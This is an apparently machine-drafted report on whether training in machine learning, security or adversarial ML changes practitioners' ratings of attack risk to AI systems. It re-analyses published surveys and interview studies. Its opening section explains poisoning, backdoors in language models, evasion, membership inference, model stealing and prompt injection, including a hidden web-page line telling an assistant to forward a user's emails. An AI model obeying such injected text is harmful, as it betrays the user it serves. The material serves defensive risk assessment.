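# How knowledge of machine learning and security affects judgements of AI attack risk

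## What is being judged, and what makes such a judgement good?

A machine learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by hand. To build a spam filter, developers collect emails that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. The result is a model. Building software this way gives attackers openings that ordinary programs lack. For example, they can tamper with the examples or search the finished model for inputs that it gets wrong. Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

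Anyone who runs, audits or insures an AI system needs some idea of how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. The people who supply these estimates differ in what they know. Some trained in machine learning and some in computer security, a few have studied adversarial machine learning (AML), and many have studied none of these. Even if the better informed give different estimates, those estimates may not be better. Judging whether they are requires a clear idea of what people are estimating and how to score their estimates.

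### The attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows and can access. Six attacks are enough for this report.

Poisoning means altering the training data so that the trained model performs worse or misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in the hope that its spam filter, which was still being trained on incoming mail, would learn to let later malicious messages through. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning is hard to do outside the laboratory because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The real cases they list all involve systems that kept updating after release.

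A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model give a chosen output whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. In the first example, BadNets (2017), researchers pasted a small patch onto some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class they had picked. The image classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, so it put any picture with the patch into that class.

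Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are open to the same attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while 100 documents were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Someone who assumes that more clean data must dilute the poison would get this wrong, so specialist knowledge could change an estimate in at least this case.

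In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, without tampering with its training, so that the model gives a wrong output. In a 2022 case, US federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had worn various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Researchers have devised cleverer attacks, such as altering stop signs so that an image model classifies them as speed limit signs.

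Membership inference means querying a model to find out whether a given record was in its training data. If the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. One of the simplest methods works because training lowers a model's error on the records used to train it. The attacker measures the model's error on the record in question and guesses "member" if it is lower than the average error on training records.

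Model stealing means copying a model's function by querying it and learning from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first such attacks to Tramèr and colleagues, who copied models from several online services that sell access to them. The copy may differ internally from the original and still do the task about as well. An attacker can also use it to prepare other attacks, which get stronger the more the attacker knows about the target.

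Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. For example, if someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page, the page may contain a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. An assistant with access to the mailbox may well do so. The model is vulnerable because it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that an outsider types into a form runs as a database command.

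### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

All six are attacks on AI systems. A criminal who has a chatbot write his phishing emails is instead using AI to attack a person. The preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines from NIST, covers the two separately, with protecting AI systems under "Secure" and stopping AI-enabled attacks under "Thwart". A third heading, "Defend", covers the use of AI in cyber defence. NIST took comments on the draft until January 2026.

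Some attacks on AI also use AI. In the second half of 2020, ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its AI-based checks, and some of the people behind them used deepfakes, which are AI-made images or videos of a person.

Some attacks on AI systems have nothing to do with machine learning. A thief who has the server password can steal the model without querying it. Vassilev and colleagues leave such cases to the ordinary classifications of computer security. But a survey respondent asked about "attacks on your AI systems" may have this kind of theft in mind, and people with a security background are perhaps more likely to think of it.

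### Likelihood, damage and concern

In the definition that Vassilev and colleagues adopt, risk depends on how likely an event is to harm a system and how severe the harm would be. For example, a model theft with a 1% chance of happening this year and a cost of 5 million euros has an expected loss of 50,000 euros, as does an evasion attack with a 50% chance and a cost of 100,000 euros. The owner might buy insurance against the theft and a cheap filter against the evasion, and would want to know whether an adviser who said "high risk" meant a likely attack or a damaging one.

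Anyone judging likelihood also has to specify which system is meant, what period is covered, and whether a failed attempt counts. The chance of a successful attack is the chance that somebody tries, multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. A person can know a lot about one of these factors and almost nothing about the other.

Surveys tend to collect looser judgements called concern ratings, which are respondents' scores for how relevant or worrying an attack is. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners (people who build, deploy or audit machine learning systems at work) and used two such scales. On one, respondents rated their "risk" of falling victim to an attack within 12 months from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). "Risk" can mean likelihood alone or likelihood and damage together, and the paper discusses the answers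 as likelihoods. A rating of 4 also has no fixed meaning, because a hospital might rate a 10% chance of attack higher than a bank would.

On the other scale, respondents rated how relevant each attack scenario was to their work, from "irrelevant" to "very relevant". Some justified their ratings by what an attacker could access, which concerns likelihood, and some by the loss of intellectual property, which concerns damage. The answer also depends on the work. If nobody outside the company can query someone's model, she is right to call model stealing irrelevant, however much she knows about it.

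Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack, in which altered training data delete the model, among the real ones to see whether respondents would rate anything at all as relevant. A check like this can show that people read the descriptions, but their ratings still cannot be treated as probabilities.

### What the assessors know

"Expertise" in this field can mean at least four things, and they bear on different parts of the estimate.

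Machine learning knowledge covers how models learn, where their data come from and how they fail even when no one is attacking them. An assessor with this knowledge can see that a spam filter which retrains on incoming mail learns from whatever strangers send it. Security knowledge covers what attackers want, what access they can get and whether they have an easier way in. A security specialist may agree that a model is easy to fool but still think an attack on it unlikely, because stealing a password is easier.

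Knowledge of adversarial machine learning (AML) is narrower than knowledge of machine learning or security. It includes knowing which attacks work, under what conditions, and how well published defences have held up. Those defences have often failed. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another that broke 13 defences. A machine learning engineer who had read only the papers proposing those defences would have reason to believe they worked.

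General education means the highest degree a person holds, in any subject. A doctorate in biology might help someone reason about probabilities, but there is no obvious reason they would know how often attackers poison training data.

These backgrounds overlap. Almost everyone who learns to attack models also learns something about how they work, so a group with AML training will usually have more machine learning training too. A simple comparison between that group and everyone else therefore can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

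It also matters how a study measures what people know. Self-reported knowledge is what respondents say they know, including the courses they say they have taken. Grosse and colleagues measured knowledge of adversarial machine learning (AML) by whether respondents ticked it in a list of subjects in which they had taken a lecture or intensive course. Respondents who ticked it may have studied it hard for a year, or spent an afternoon on it and retained nothing. Grosse and colleagues list the lack of a knowledge test among their study's limitations.

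*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of 15 practitioners, used both a quiz and self-ratings to measure knowledge. Participants answered eight multiple-choice questions on machine learning and got 6.64 right on average, compared with the 2.66 expected from guessing. Bieringer and colleagues say they do not know how reliable the quiz is, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Participants rated their own knowledge of attacks on a scale from "never heard" to "familiar", where the top rating meant they could write down the mathematics. Only one of the 14 who answered chose that rating for any attack.

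The list of attacks included two obscure terms to detect participants who overstated their knowledge. Most participants said they did not know these terms, which suggests they answered honestly. But one of the terms was "neural trojans", which are much the same as backdoors. A person could understand the attack and truthfully say they did not know the term, so self-ratings of this kind partly measure vocabulary.

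### Marking the estimates

If assessors state actual probabilities, and someone later establishes which systems attackers hit, the assessors' judgements can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated assessor gives events a 20% probability, about 20% of them happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Calibration can be measured only over many estimates. If a system with a stated 10% risk of attack is attacked, that one case does not show whether the assessor is well calibrated. Researchers who score experts, such as Roger Cooke, therefore ask each expert a series of questions with known answers.

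Overconfidence is a calibration failure in which an assessor states more certainty than the record supports. For example, events they give a 95% chance might happen only 70% of the time. An assessor can be overconfident without being alarmed, as when they give attacks a 1% chance but the frequency is 10%.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the mean of (p − o)² over all events, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25.

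Suppose attackers hit 2 of 20 systems in a year. Assessor A had estimated a 10% chance of attack for every system. Assessor B had estimated 60% for these two and 30% for the other 18.

A: (2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²) / 20 = (1.62 + 0.18) / 20 = 0.09

B: (2 × 0.4² + 18 × 0.3²) / 20 = (0.32 + 1.62) / 20 = 0.097

A scores slightly better than B. A is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the systems were attacked, as A predicted, but has no discrimination, meaning that A can't tell which systems are in danger. B identified both targets but overstated the overall risk, with probabilities that add up to 6.6 expected attacks when only 2 occurred.

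The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination, plus a term that depends only on how common attacks are. That term is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both assessors. A has no calibration error and no discrimination, so A scores 0.09. B has a calibration error of 0.097 and discrimination of 0.09, so B scores 0.097 − 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.097.

A is more useful to an insurer who covers all 20 systems, because A's total is right, while B is more useful to a security team with money to protect only two. B's fault is also easier to fix. If B kept the 60% and cut the 30% to 5%, the score would drop to 0.018. A gives all 20 systems the same figure, and changing that figure would not help A tell them apart.

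An attack on one more system could also have reversed the ranking. If that system had been one to which B gave 30%, A would have scored 0.13 and B 0.117. Twenty systems are too few to settle who is the better judge.

Suppose A takes a course on attacks, becomes more worried, and now says 40% for every system instead of 10%. A's score worsens from 0.09 to 0.18 if attackers hit 2 of the 20 systems, but improves from 0.33 to 0.24 if they hit 8. The same increase in worry can therefore make A more or less accurate, depending on the number of attacks. A study which finds that trained people are more worried does not show whether they are more accurate. Testing that requires their stated probabilities and a record of what happened.

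## Are people trained in attacks on machine learning more worried about them?

In the survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, respondents who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning (AML) rated all five real attacks in the questionnaire as more relevant to their work than the other respondents did. The two groups did not clearly differ in how they judged the risk of an attack in the next 12 months. Some of the gap in relevance may come from people who gave no rating, and the survey cannot show whether the courses caused the rest.

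### How the survey worked

Grosse and colleagues used an anonymous online questionnaire with 32 questions. They began with a free-text question about security challenges, before mentioning any attack, so that respondents would name concerns they already had. They then asked the 12-month risk question, followed by questions about the individual attacks, the respondent's organisation and, last, the respondent's own background.

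Respondents read a two-sentence description of each attack that didn't name it, so someone who had never heard the word "evasion" could still rate that attack. They answered the question "Do you consider the following threat scenario relevant in your work?" by choosing "very relevant", "relevant", "not very relevant", "irrelevant", "I don't know" or "I don't understand threat scenario".

The researchers first recruited people they knew. They then sent direct messages to members of online communities for machine learning practitioners, because general posts on social media brought in fewer people. One community belonged to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models. Participants were not paid. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the topic or thought it irrelevant to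 their field. The sample is therefore not random, although its mix of ages, degrees and genders roughly matches that of a survey of more than 25,000 people by Kaggle, a data science website.

The answers were collected before language models were widely used. One respondent mentioned the Log4J vulnerability, which became public in December 2021. *Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) presented the first results at a workshop the following summer, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Grosse and colleagues published the full study in a peer-reviewed journal in 2023. The questionnaire does not include prompt injection. In 2022, practitioners who knew about attacks on models had probably learned about them from a course or research papers. Many people with no training have since seen someone trick a chatbot, so the gap between trained and untrained people may be different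 now.

### Ratings with and without a course

When asked "In which of these areas have you taken a lecture or intense course?", 40 respondents ticked AML and 99 did not. The 40 are the "trained" respondents below.

| Attack | Average rating, trained (40) | Average rating, untrained (99) | Chance that a trained respondent gives the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.88 | 2.17 | 0.64 |
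| Evasion | 2.65 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| Backdoor | 2.38 | 1.51 | 0.65 |
| Membership inference | 2.40 | 1.42 | 0.65 |
| Model stealing | 2.35 | 1.44 | 0.62 |
| Invented attack | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The averages are from the appendix of the paper by Grosse and colleagues, and the last column follows from their test statistics. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the ratings, so the step from "irrelevant" to "not very relevant" need not be as big as the step from "relevant" to "very relevant". The test compares every trained respondent with every untrained one, which makes 40 × 99 = 3,960 pairs, and counts the pairs in which the trained person gave the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. For evasion the count is 2,580, and 2,580 / 3,960 = 0.65.

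If training made no difference, this number would be 0.5. A value of 0.65 means that the trained person is more concerned in about 65 out of 100 pairs, with ties split evenly between the two. The groups do differ, but a manager who knows only that one of two colleagues has taken an AML course would often be wrong about which of them is more concerned about evasion.

For each of the five real attacks, the p-value is below 0.02. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups were alike, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The gap for the invented attack is smaller and not significant (p = 0.33), which suggests that trained respondents did not simply mark every attack as relevant.

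On the 12-month question, about half of all respondents rated their risk as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high. The trained group's ratings were slightly higher, but the gap was smaller than for evasion (a chance of 0.56, compared with 0.65) and was not significant (p = 0.25).

The survey is too small to show whether training changes what people see as relevant without changing how likely they think an attack is. With groups of 40 and 99, the margin of error on these numbers is roughly 0.1 either way, so the true figure for 12-month risk could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.67. That range includes 0.65, so the results are compatible with training having the same effect on both questions. The effects could well differ, though, because a trained engineer might understand exactly how someone could fool her model and still doubt that anyone will try this year.

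Grosse and colleagues found that respondents who gave a higher 12-month risk also rated poisoning (p = 0.002) and evasion (p = 0.003) as more relevant. They found no such link for the other attacks.

### Machine learning courses, education, role and sector

For general machine learning knowledge, Grosse and colleagues compared the 114 respondents who had taken a machine learning course with the 25 who had not. They found significant differences only for evasion (2.16 against 1.24) and membership inference (1.87 against 0.96), but these gaps are about as large as those for AML. The difference for poisoning (2.55 against 1.56) is larger than the AML gap but missed significance (p = 0.07). With only 25 people in the smaller group, the test could easily miss a real difference.

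The two comparisons overlap. According to the percentages in the paper, 39 of the 40 people with an AML course had also taken a machine learning course, so we can work out approximate averages for three groups. For evasion, the average is about 1.2 for the 24 people with neither course, about 1.9 for the 75 with only the machine learning course, and 2.65 for the 40 with an AML course. The averages for the other four attacks follow the same order. On these figures, the increase in concern associated with general machine learning training is nearly as large as the further increase associated with AML training. However, the average for the group of 24 is the least certain of the three because the group is small.

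Respondents also graded their machine learning knowledge on a five-step scale. "High knowledge" meant applying machine learning very frequently or creating cutting-edge software, so the scale measured use as much as understanding. The comparison of 114 with 25 uses the list of courses, not this scale.

Grosse and colleagues expected machine learning knowledge to matter, because most of the attacks exploit how models work, and expected general education to make no difference. Education predicted neither the 12-month estimates (p = 0.42) nor concern about the individual attacks. This is weak evidence that education has no effect, because almost half of the respondents had a master's degree as their highest qualification, which leaves little variation to study. The possible answers also included "training/apprenticeship" and "other", which a regression that treats education as a single scale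 would have to rank even though they have no obvious place between high school and doctorate.

Respondents' roles made no significant difference to their concern about any real attack. Grosse and colleagues had reasoned that engineers might see more threats than product managers because they are closer to the running model. They contrast their result with an earlier survey of 83 practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues, which found more security awareness among people who develop models than among those who only apply them. But that survey's awareness score also covered ordinary computer security, so the two surveys do not directly contradict each other.

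The labels in the role comparison also appear to be swapped. The paper reports 48 people in technical roles and 91 in non-technical ones. But its description of the sample includes about 33 machine learning engineers, 29 machine learning researchers and 28 data scientists, which is about 90 people in clearly technical jobs. It includes only 17 domain experts, auditors and product owners, so the group of 91 is almost certainly the technical one.

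Swapping the labels doesn't change the null result for the real attacks, but it helps explain why the group labelled technical rated the invented attack higher (0.69 against 0.03, p = 0.05). With the labels corrected, the higher rating came from people in less technical jobs. The attack's description contradicts itself, since it starts with deleting an untrained model and ends with deleting a model after training. People who train models for a living are more likely to notice this.

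Sector mattered more than AML courses. The 15 respondents from IT security firms rated backdoors 3.0 on average, compared with 1.6 for everyone else (p = 0.002). They also rated evasion (2.73 against 1.90) and membership inference (2.60 against 1.60) significantly higher. The difference for poisoning was not quite significant, and the difference for model stealing was small. The chance that a respondent from IT security rates backdoors higher than someone from another sector is 0.74, which is larger than any of the figures for AML courses, although it is based on only 15 IT security respondents.

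The 18 respondents from healthcare did not worry more about membership inference than the others (1.67 against 1.71), although Grosse and colleagues had also expected a difference here because hospitals hold sensitive records. The researchers caution that their tests of role and of healthcare may have been too weak to detect real differences.

Respondents also said whether they had taken a security course, which is a more direct measure of security training than working for an IT security firm. About 48 of them had. Grosse and colleagues don't report whether these people were more concerned than the rest, so it remains open whether security knowledge by itself goes with more worry about attacks on AI, although the answers needed to check were collected on the same form.

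### Chance and misprints

The appendix lists 39 comparisons between groups of respondents, covering sector, role, courses and gender, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple testing. If none of the differences were real, about two of the 39 should still come out significant at the 0.05 level. Fifteen have a p-value of 0.05 or less after rounding, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

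The simplest correction for the five AML results, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.01. Evasion and membership inference pass, poisoning and backdoors are borderline, and model stealing fails. Holm's correction is less strict but equally valid. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 5, the next smallest with 0.05 / 4, and so on, and all five results pass it.

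A Bonferroni correction for all 39 comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0013, and none of the five AML results would pass. This seems too strict, because Grosse and colleagues had reason beforehand to expect more concern among people with AML knowledge, and all five differences are in that direction. But the same 40 people gave all five ratings. A trained respondent who is worried in general will give higher ratings throughout, so the five results are closer to one finding than to five independent ones.

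The paper's text and appendix give different p-values for three comparisons between trained and untrained respondents. In the text, trained respondents work for organisations with significantly more protective measures, such as guidelines and security testing (p = 0.0024). In the appendix, the p-value for this comparison is 0.05, with averages of 3.45 measures for trained respondents and 2.72 for untrained ones. For the number of past attacks, the p-value is 0.15 in the text and 0.94 in the appendix. For what seems to be the 12-month question, it is 0.5 in the text and 0.25 in the appendix. Recalculating the p-values from the test statistics gives the appendix's figure in all three cases, so the result on protective measures is borderline rather than strong.

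A more worrying error affects the 12-month estimates. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 5, but the appendix gives averages of 5.5 for the trained group and 4.93 for the untrained group. An average of 5.5 is impossible. An average of 4.93 would mean that nearly everyone had answered "very high", but half of them answered "low" or "very low".

Someone may have doubled the numbers in this row. Half of 5.5 is 2.75 and half of 4.93 is about 2.47, both close to the overall average of 2.5 implied by a separate table that splits the same question by gender. The test result would still hold, because doubling every answer does not change their order. But the row might instead belong to another question, in which case the paper has no usable comparison of 12-month risk between trained and untrained people. All these figures come from the preprint, and the journal edition may have corrected some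 of them.

### People who gave no rating

The biggest weakness in the AML result is the treatment of people who did not rate an attack. A respondent could answer "I don't know" or "I don't understand threat scenario", or skip the question. Such replies should be left out of the average, but the appendix's comparisons by course, role and sector all include the full 139 people, and Grosse and colleagues note there that they coded replies without a rating.

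The chosen code does not seem to be neutral. The 15 people from IT security firms gave poisoning an average rating of exactly 3.0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.97. Some must therefore have rated it above 3, so the four real ratings probably run from 1 for "irrelevant" to 4 for "very relevant". On that scale, the invented attack would have averaged 1 even if every respondent had called it irrelevant, but its average across all respondents is 0.26.

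Other figures suggest the same thing. Women's average rating for the invented attack was −0.15, which is possible only if some replies counted as negative numbers. The standard deviation for this attack is 1.85, but ratings between 1 and 4 can hardly have a standard deviation above 1.5. The regression for 12-month risk has a step between −1 and 1, which suggests that the researchers entered a missing answer to that question as −1.

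If this reading is right, "I don't know" counted as less concern than "irrelevant". For example, an accountant who audits AI systems but cannot follow the description of membership inference might tick "I don't understand threat scenario". She would then be counted among the least worried people in the survey. Untrained people are more likely to give this answer, which would lower their averages regardless of what those who understood the question think.

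Missing ratings could produce a very large gap. Suppose that missing ratings count as −1, and that the people who do rate evasion average 2.8 in both groups. Suppose also that 4% of the trained and 28% of the untrained give no rating:

Trained: 0.96 × 2.8 + 0.04 × (−1) = 2.65

Untrained: 0.72 × 2.8 + 0.28 × (−1) = 1.74

These are almost exactly the published averages of 2.65 and 1.73, without any difference in concern among the people who gave a rating.

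This extreme case does not quite fit, because it would give the untrained group's scores a standard deviation above the published 1.67. The averages and standard deviations would both fit if about 5% of the trained group and 22% of the untrained group gave no rating. Among those who did rate evasion, the trained would then average about 2.85 and the untrained about 2.5. The gap would shrink from 0.92 to around 0.35, and the chance of 0.65 would fall to about 0.59.

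That estimate holds only if missing replies were coded as −1. If they were all coded as −2, the remaining gap would be larger, about 0.5. If "I don't know" was coded as 0 and only the other missing replies as negative, missing ratings could still explain the whole gap. The published tables don't show how much of the gap comes from missing ratings, but anyone with the raw data could find out in a few minutes by excluding people who gave no rating and rerunning the test.

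Another hint is that the standard deviation among untrained respondents rises from 1.44 for poisoning, which everyone was asked about first, to 1.89 for model stealing, which came last, as one would expect if more and more of them stopped giving ratings. Grosse and colleagues suspect that respondents got tired, and offer this as one reason why poisoning has the highest average.

This problem probably affects the comparison by machine learning course more. Among the 25 people who had not taken such a course, the standard deviation for poisoning is 2.04, again higher than is possible with real ratings from 1 to 4. Their averages may be low mostly because some of them could not answer.

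Responses to the invented attack also don't show how many untrained people failed to understand the real attacks. A trained respondent who recognizes that it is invented could reasonably answer "irrelevant" or "I don't understand threat scenario", and these two answers seem to have received different codes. The small gap on this attack does show that training did not raise every score.

Being unable to judge an attack is still a meaningful difference between trained and untrained people, but it has different consequences from being unconcerned. People who know they don't understand an attack may ask a specialist, which people who are sure it is irrelevant have no reason to do. A company deciding who should assess its AI systems would want to tell these two groups apart, but the averages combine them.

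### Which way does the cause run?

Even if some of the gap is real, we cannot tell from the survey whether courses caused it. Learning about attacks might make people worry, but people who already worry also have a reason to learn more. Respondents did not say when they took their courses or what they thought beforehand. Grosse and colleagues sometimes write as if courses caused the gap, for example when they state that knowledge increases concern. They also present the survey as confirming that education matters, a question that Bieringer and colleagues had raised in their interviews. Elsewhere, they more carefully call the relationship a "chicken-egg problem".

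The way the researchers recruited respondents may have strengthened the second effect. People who join an online community for a library of attacks and defences are already interested in the subject. If many of the trained respondents came from that community, the survey compares enthusiasts with everyone else, and their training may have added little to their concern.

A third possibility is that people's jobs explain both the course and the rating. Respondents rated whether attacks were relevant "in your work". If an engineer builds malware filters, people try to get past her model every day. This gives her employer a reason to send her on an AML course, and it gives her a reason to call evasion very relevant. She would give the same answer if she had learned everything on the job. The high ratings from IT security firms fit this explanation. So does the slightly larger number of protective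 measures at trained respondents' organisations, though that difference is borderline. Respondents also often cited their own application when they explained why they thought an attack was irrelevant.

Academics make the comparison even harder. Around 35 respondents had no industry experience. Some academics told the researchers they had answered from the perspective of recent work in industry, but the data do not show which respondents these were. Someone who researches evasion has almost certainly taken a course in it, and it is by definition very relevant to her work. A few such people among the 40 could noticeably raise the trained group's average.

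Security training is another possible confounder. About 25 of the 40 people who had taken an AML course (62%) had also taken a security course, compared with about 23 of the other 99 (23%). If security courses make people take attackers more seriously in general, some of the apparent effect of AML knowledge would be due to security knowledge. With the raw data, one could begin to test this by comparing people who had taken a security course but no AML course with people who had taken neither, though the groups would be small.

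If courses cause concern, a company that sends its staff on an AML course should see their ratings rise. If people's jobs explain both their training and their concern, the ratings would barely change, because those whose systems have real opponents are already worried. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after a course and, at the same two times, survey similar people who did not take it. They should also ask separately whether people understand the attack and how relevant they think it is, so that better understanding is not mistaken for greater concern.

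## How do practitioners decide whether an attack matters to them?

Practitioners mostly judge an attack by asking whether an outsider could reach their data or model, and whether anyone would bother. Many people who call an attack irrelevant probably answer these questions correctly. Others get them wrong because they misunderstand what the attack requires. Both groups give the same rating, so telling them apart requires looking at their reasons.

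### Attacks drawn on a whiteboard

Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for about 40 minutes each. Participants described a machine learning project they worked on, sketched its parts on an online whiteboard and talked about security threats to it. The interviewers then gave them short descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference, and asked them to add any relevant attacks to the sketch in a different colour. Bieringer and colleagues date the interviews to 2019 but say they held them remotely because of COVID-19, so the year is probably wrong.

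The participants had done well on the machine learning quiz, and most had heard of the common attacks. But when reasoning about these attacks, several applied ideas from ordinary computer security. One participant thought that evasion would require an attacker to know "which keys we use". Another thought membership inference would require breaking into the company's computers, though it only requires the model's answers to queries. A third took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a Python module (a piece of software that programmers import) and drew it there. This was partly due to the researchers' vocabulary, since "backdoor" has that meaning in ordinary security.

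This confusion can make people rate an attack's risk too high or too low. Someone who thinks evasion requires a stolen key will underestimate its risk if the public can use the model. Someone who thinks model stealing means copying files from a server may rate its risk highly even if no outsider can query the model.

Participants distinguished between the two fields, however. Eleven mentioned data breaches and three mentioned membership inference, but the two topics came up together only twice. Participants also accepted ordinary threats as real but doubted attacks on models. Seven of the 15 doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to carry them out. One, who worked in healthcare, wondered what anyone could gain "by fooling our model". Four thought security was someone else's responsibility, such as the client's or another team's.

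Nine participants believed they already had working defences. Some had protection they didn't know about. For example, one team sent inputs that confused its model back into the training data. This can make attacks harder, but the team did it only to improve accuracy. Bieringer and colleagues counted anything that makes attacks harder as a defence, so these measures might not stop a determined attacker.

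Researchers who study attacks on machine learning usually test one model in isolation, but 11 of the 15 participants described their project as a sequence of steps, and six described several models or several such sequences. This wider view can improve a risk estimate. For example, fooling a model may not be enough to cause harm if a person reviews everything it flags. But the wider view also made some participants vague. When an interviewer asked one of them to specify a threat, he replied, "It's like everywhere. Internal threats, external threats."

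Bieringer and colleagues found no strong relation between participants' reported training and how well they reasoned about attacks. One participant who had taken lectures on adversarial machine learning (AML) suggested that poisoning might be a problem for neural networks, although it affects other models too. Another, who reported no training in security or AML, correctly explained how someone could steal his company's model by sending it 100,000 images and training a new model on the outputs. Although these are single remarks from a small sample, they are a reason for caution about the survey of 139 practitioners, which relied on self-reported courses.

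### The reasons people wrote down

In that survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to explain in their own words why each attack was relevant or irrelevant to their work. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several. The table shows the most common reasons for calling an attack irrelevant, counting only cases where both researchers chose the same category.

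| Reason for irrelevance | Poisoning (51 replies) | Evasion (49 replies) | Membership inference (45 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the data or query the model | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| The attack does not fit the use case | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Doubts about the attacker | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| A person checks the data | 5 | – | – |
| Some other defence is in place | 5 | 4 | – |
| The data are not sensitive | – | – | 9 |

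A dash means that Grosse and colleagues do not list that reason for the attack. For model stealing, the most common reason was the use case, with 13 mentions. The two researchers agreed less often about the answers on membership inference and model stealing than about those on poisoning and evasion, so small differences in these counts mean little.

Respondents who called an attack relevant tended to cite the damage it could cause. For membership inference, respondents mentioned the resulting data breach in 21 answers. For model stealing, they mentioned the loss of intellectual property in eight answers and the profit to a competitor in five. The most common reason for taking evasion seriously was its effect on the model's performance, with 11 mentions.

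Most reasons practitioners give for considering an attack irrelevant concern its likelihood rather than its impact. Two groups may therefore rate an attack differently partly because one was thinking about likelihood and the other about impact.

Some practitioners dismissed attacks for mistaken reasons. In five answers, they dismissed evasion by talking about the training data, which an evasion attack does not alter. One respondent thought membership inference very unlikely because the company's models are trained on old articles and then used on new ones. An attacker could still test whether an old article was in the training data. If the articles were all public, the respondent was probably right that the attack did not matter, but for the wrong reason. The same reasoning would lead to the wrong conclusion at a company that trained its models on old medical records.

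Practitioners who talk about ordinary security may also understand attacks on machine learning. In the answers to their opening question about security challenges, Grosse and colleagues counted 35 mentions of ordinary security problems and 21 of attacks on machine learning. One respondent knew about evasion and poisoning but ranked them lower, explaining that traditional attacks also work on AI systems and "still seem to be most prevalent". Without that explanation, the answer would have looked like one from someone who had never heard of evasion or poisoning.

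### Attack or accident?

Practitioners also disagree about whether a failure that looks like an attack is one. In six survey answers, they called evasion relevant but not a security issue. One of these respondents thought it might be "a case of overfitting", where a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Two respondents reported image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Another described a model that got worse after retraining because one family of malware was so common in the training data. This resembled a poisoning attack, but the respondent blamed a badly configured filter.

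The malware case may well have been an accident, but an attacker could have produced the same result by flooding the system with one kind of malware. Someone would have to investigate where the samples came from to tell which it was. A team that always assumes such cases are accidents will record no attacks and may take this as evidence that attacks are rare.

A fraud filter's error rate on ordinary payments is a poor guide to the losses a criminal could cause. Suppose the filter wrongly approves one in 10,000 ordinary payments. If it handles 1,000 payments a day, it makes this mistake about once every ten days. But a criminal who finds out which kind of payment it wrongly approves can send only payments of that kind, and the filter may approve all of them.

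Attackers can exploit AI systems without knowing any theory. A participant from a cybersecurity company told Bieringer and colleagues that "common criminals" were exploiting gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud, and had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. Someone who thinks of evasion as a mathematical exercise may doubt that anyone would attempt it, even while people are getting past their model by trial and error.

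Practitioners can also rate an attack as a high concern because they worry about accidents. Engineers who know that models fail on unusual inputs may call evasion very relevant without expecting any attacker. This could partly explain why people who have taken machine learning courses give higher ratings, though the published results don't allow a test.

### People who could not assess their own risk

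Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers hired through the freelancing website Upwork. They did not mention security when recruiting, to avoid over-representing people interested in it. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning (AML). Some confused it with generative adversarial networks, a method in which two neural networks train against each other, usually to produce realistic images.

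Only one participant had tested a model for weaknesses to these attacks, and none monitored for them. Some did try to make their models fail. One told his teammates to give the model any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke it. Tests like this can reveal that a model cannot handle negative numbers or very long sentences, but they are unlikely to find an input carefully constructed by an attacker. Developers could therefore become more confident in a model that passes, even though it is no harder to attack.

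Two participants gave reasons like those in the table above, and both were mistaken. One worked for a company whose models were available through an API, an interface that lets other programs send them queries. He thought an attacker would need deep access to the company's internal systems to carry out evasion. But attackers can often construct the inputs needed for evasion by querying a model from outside.

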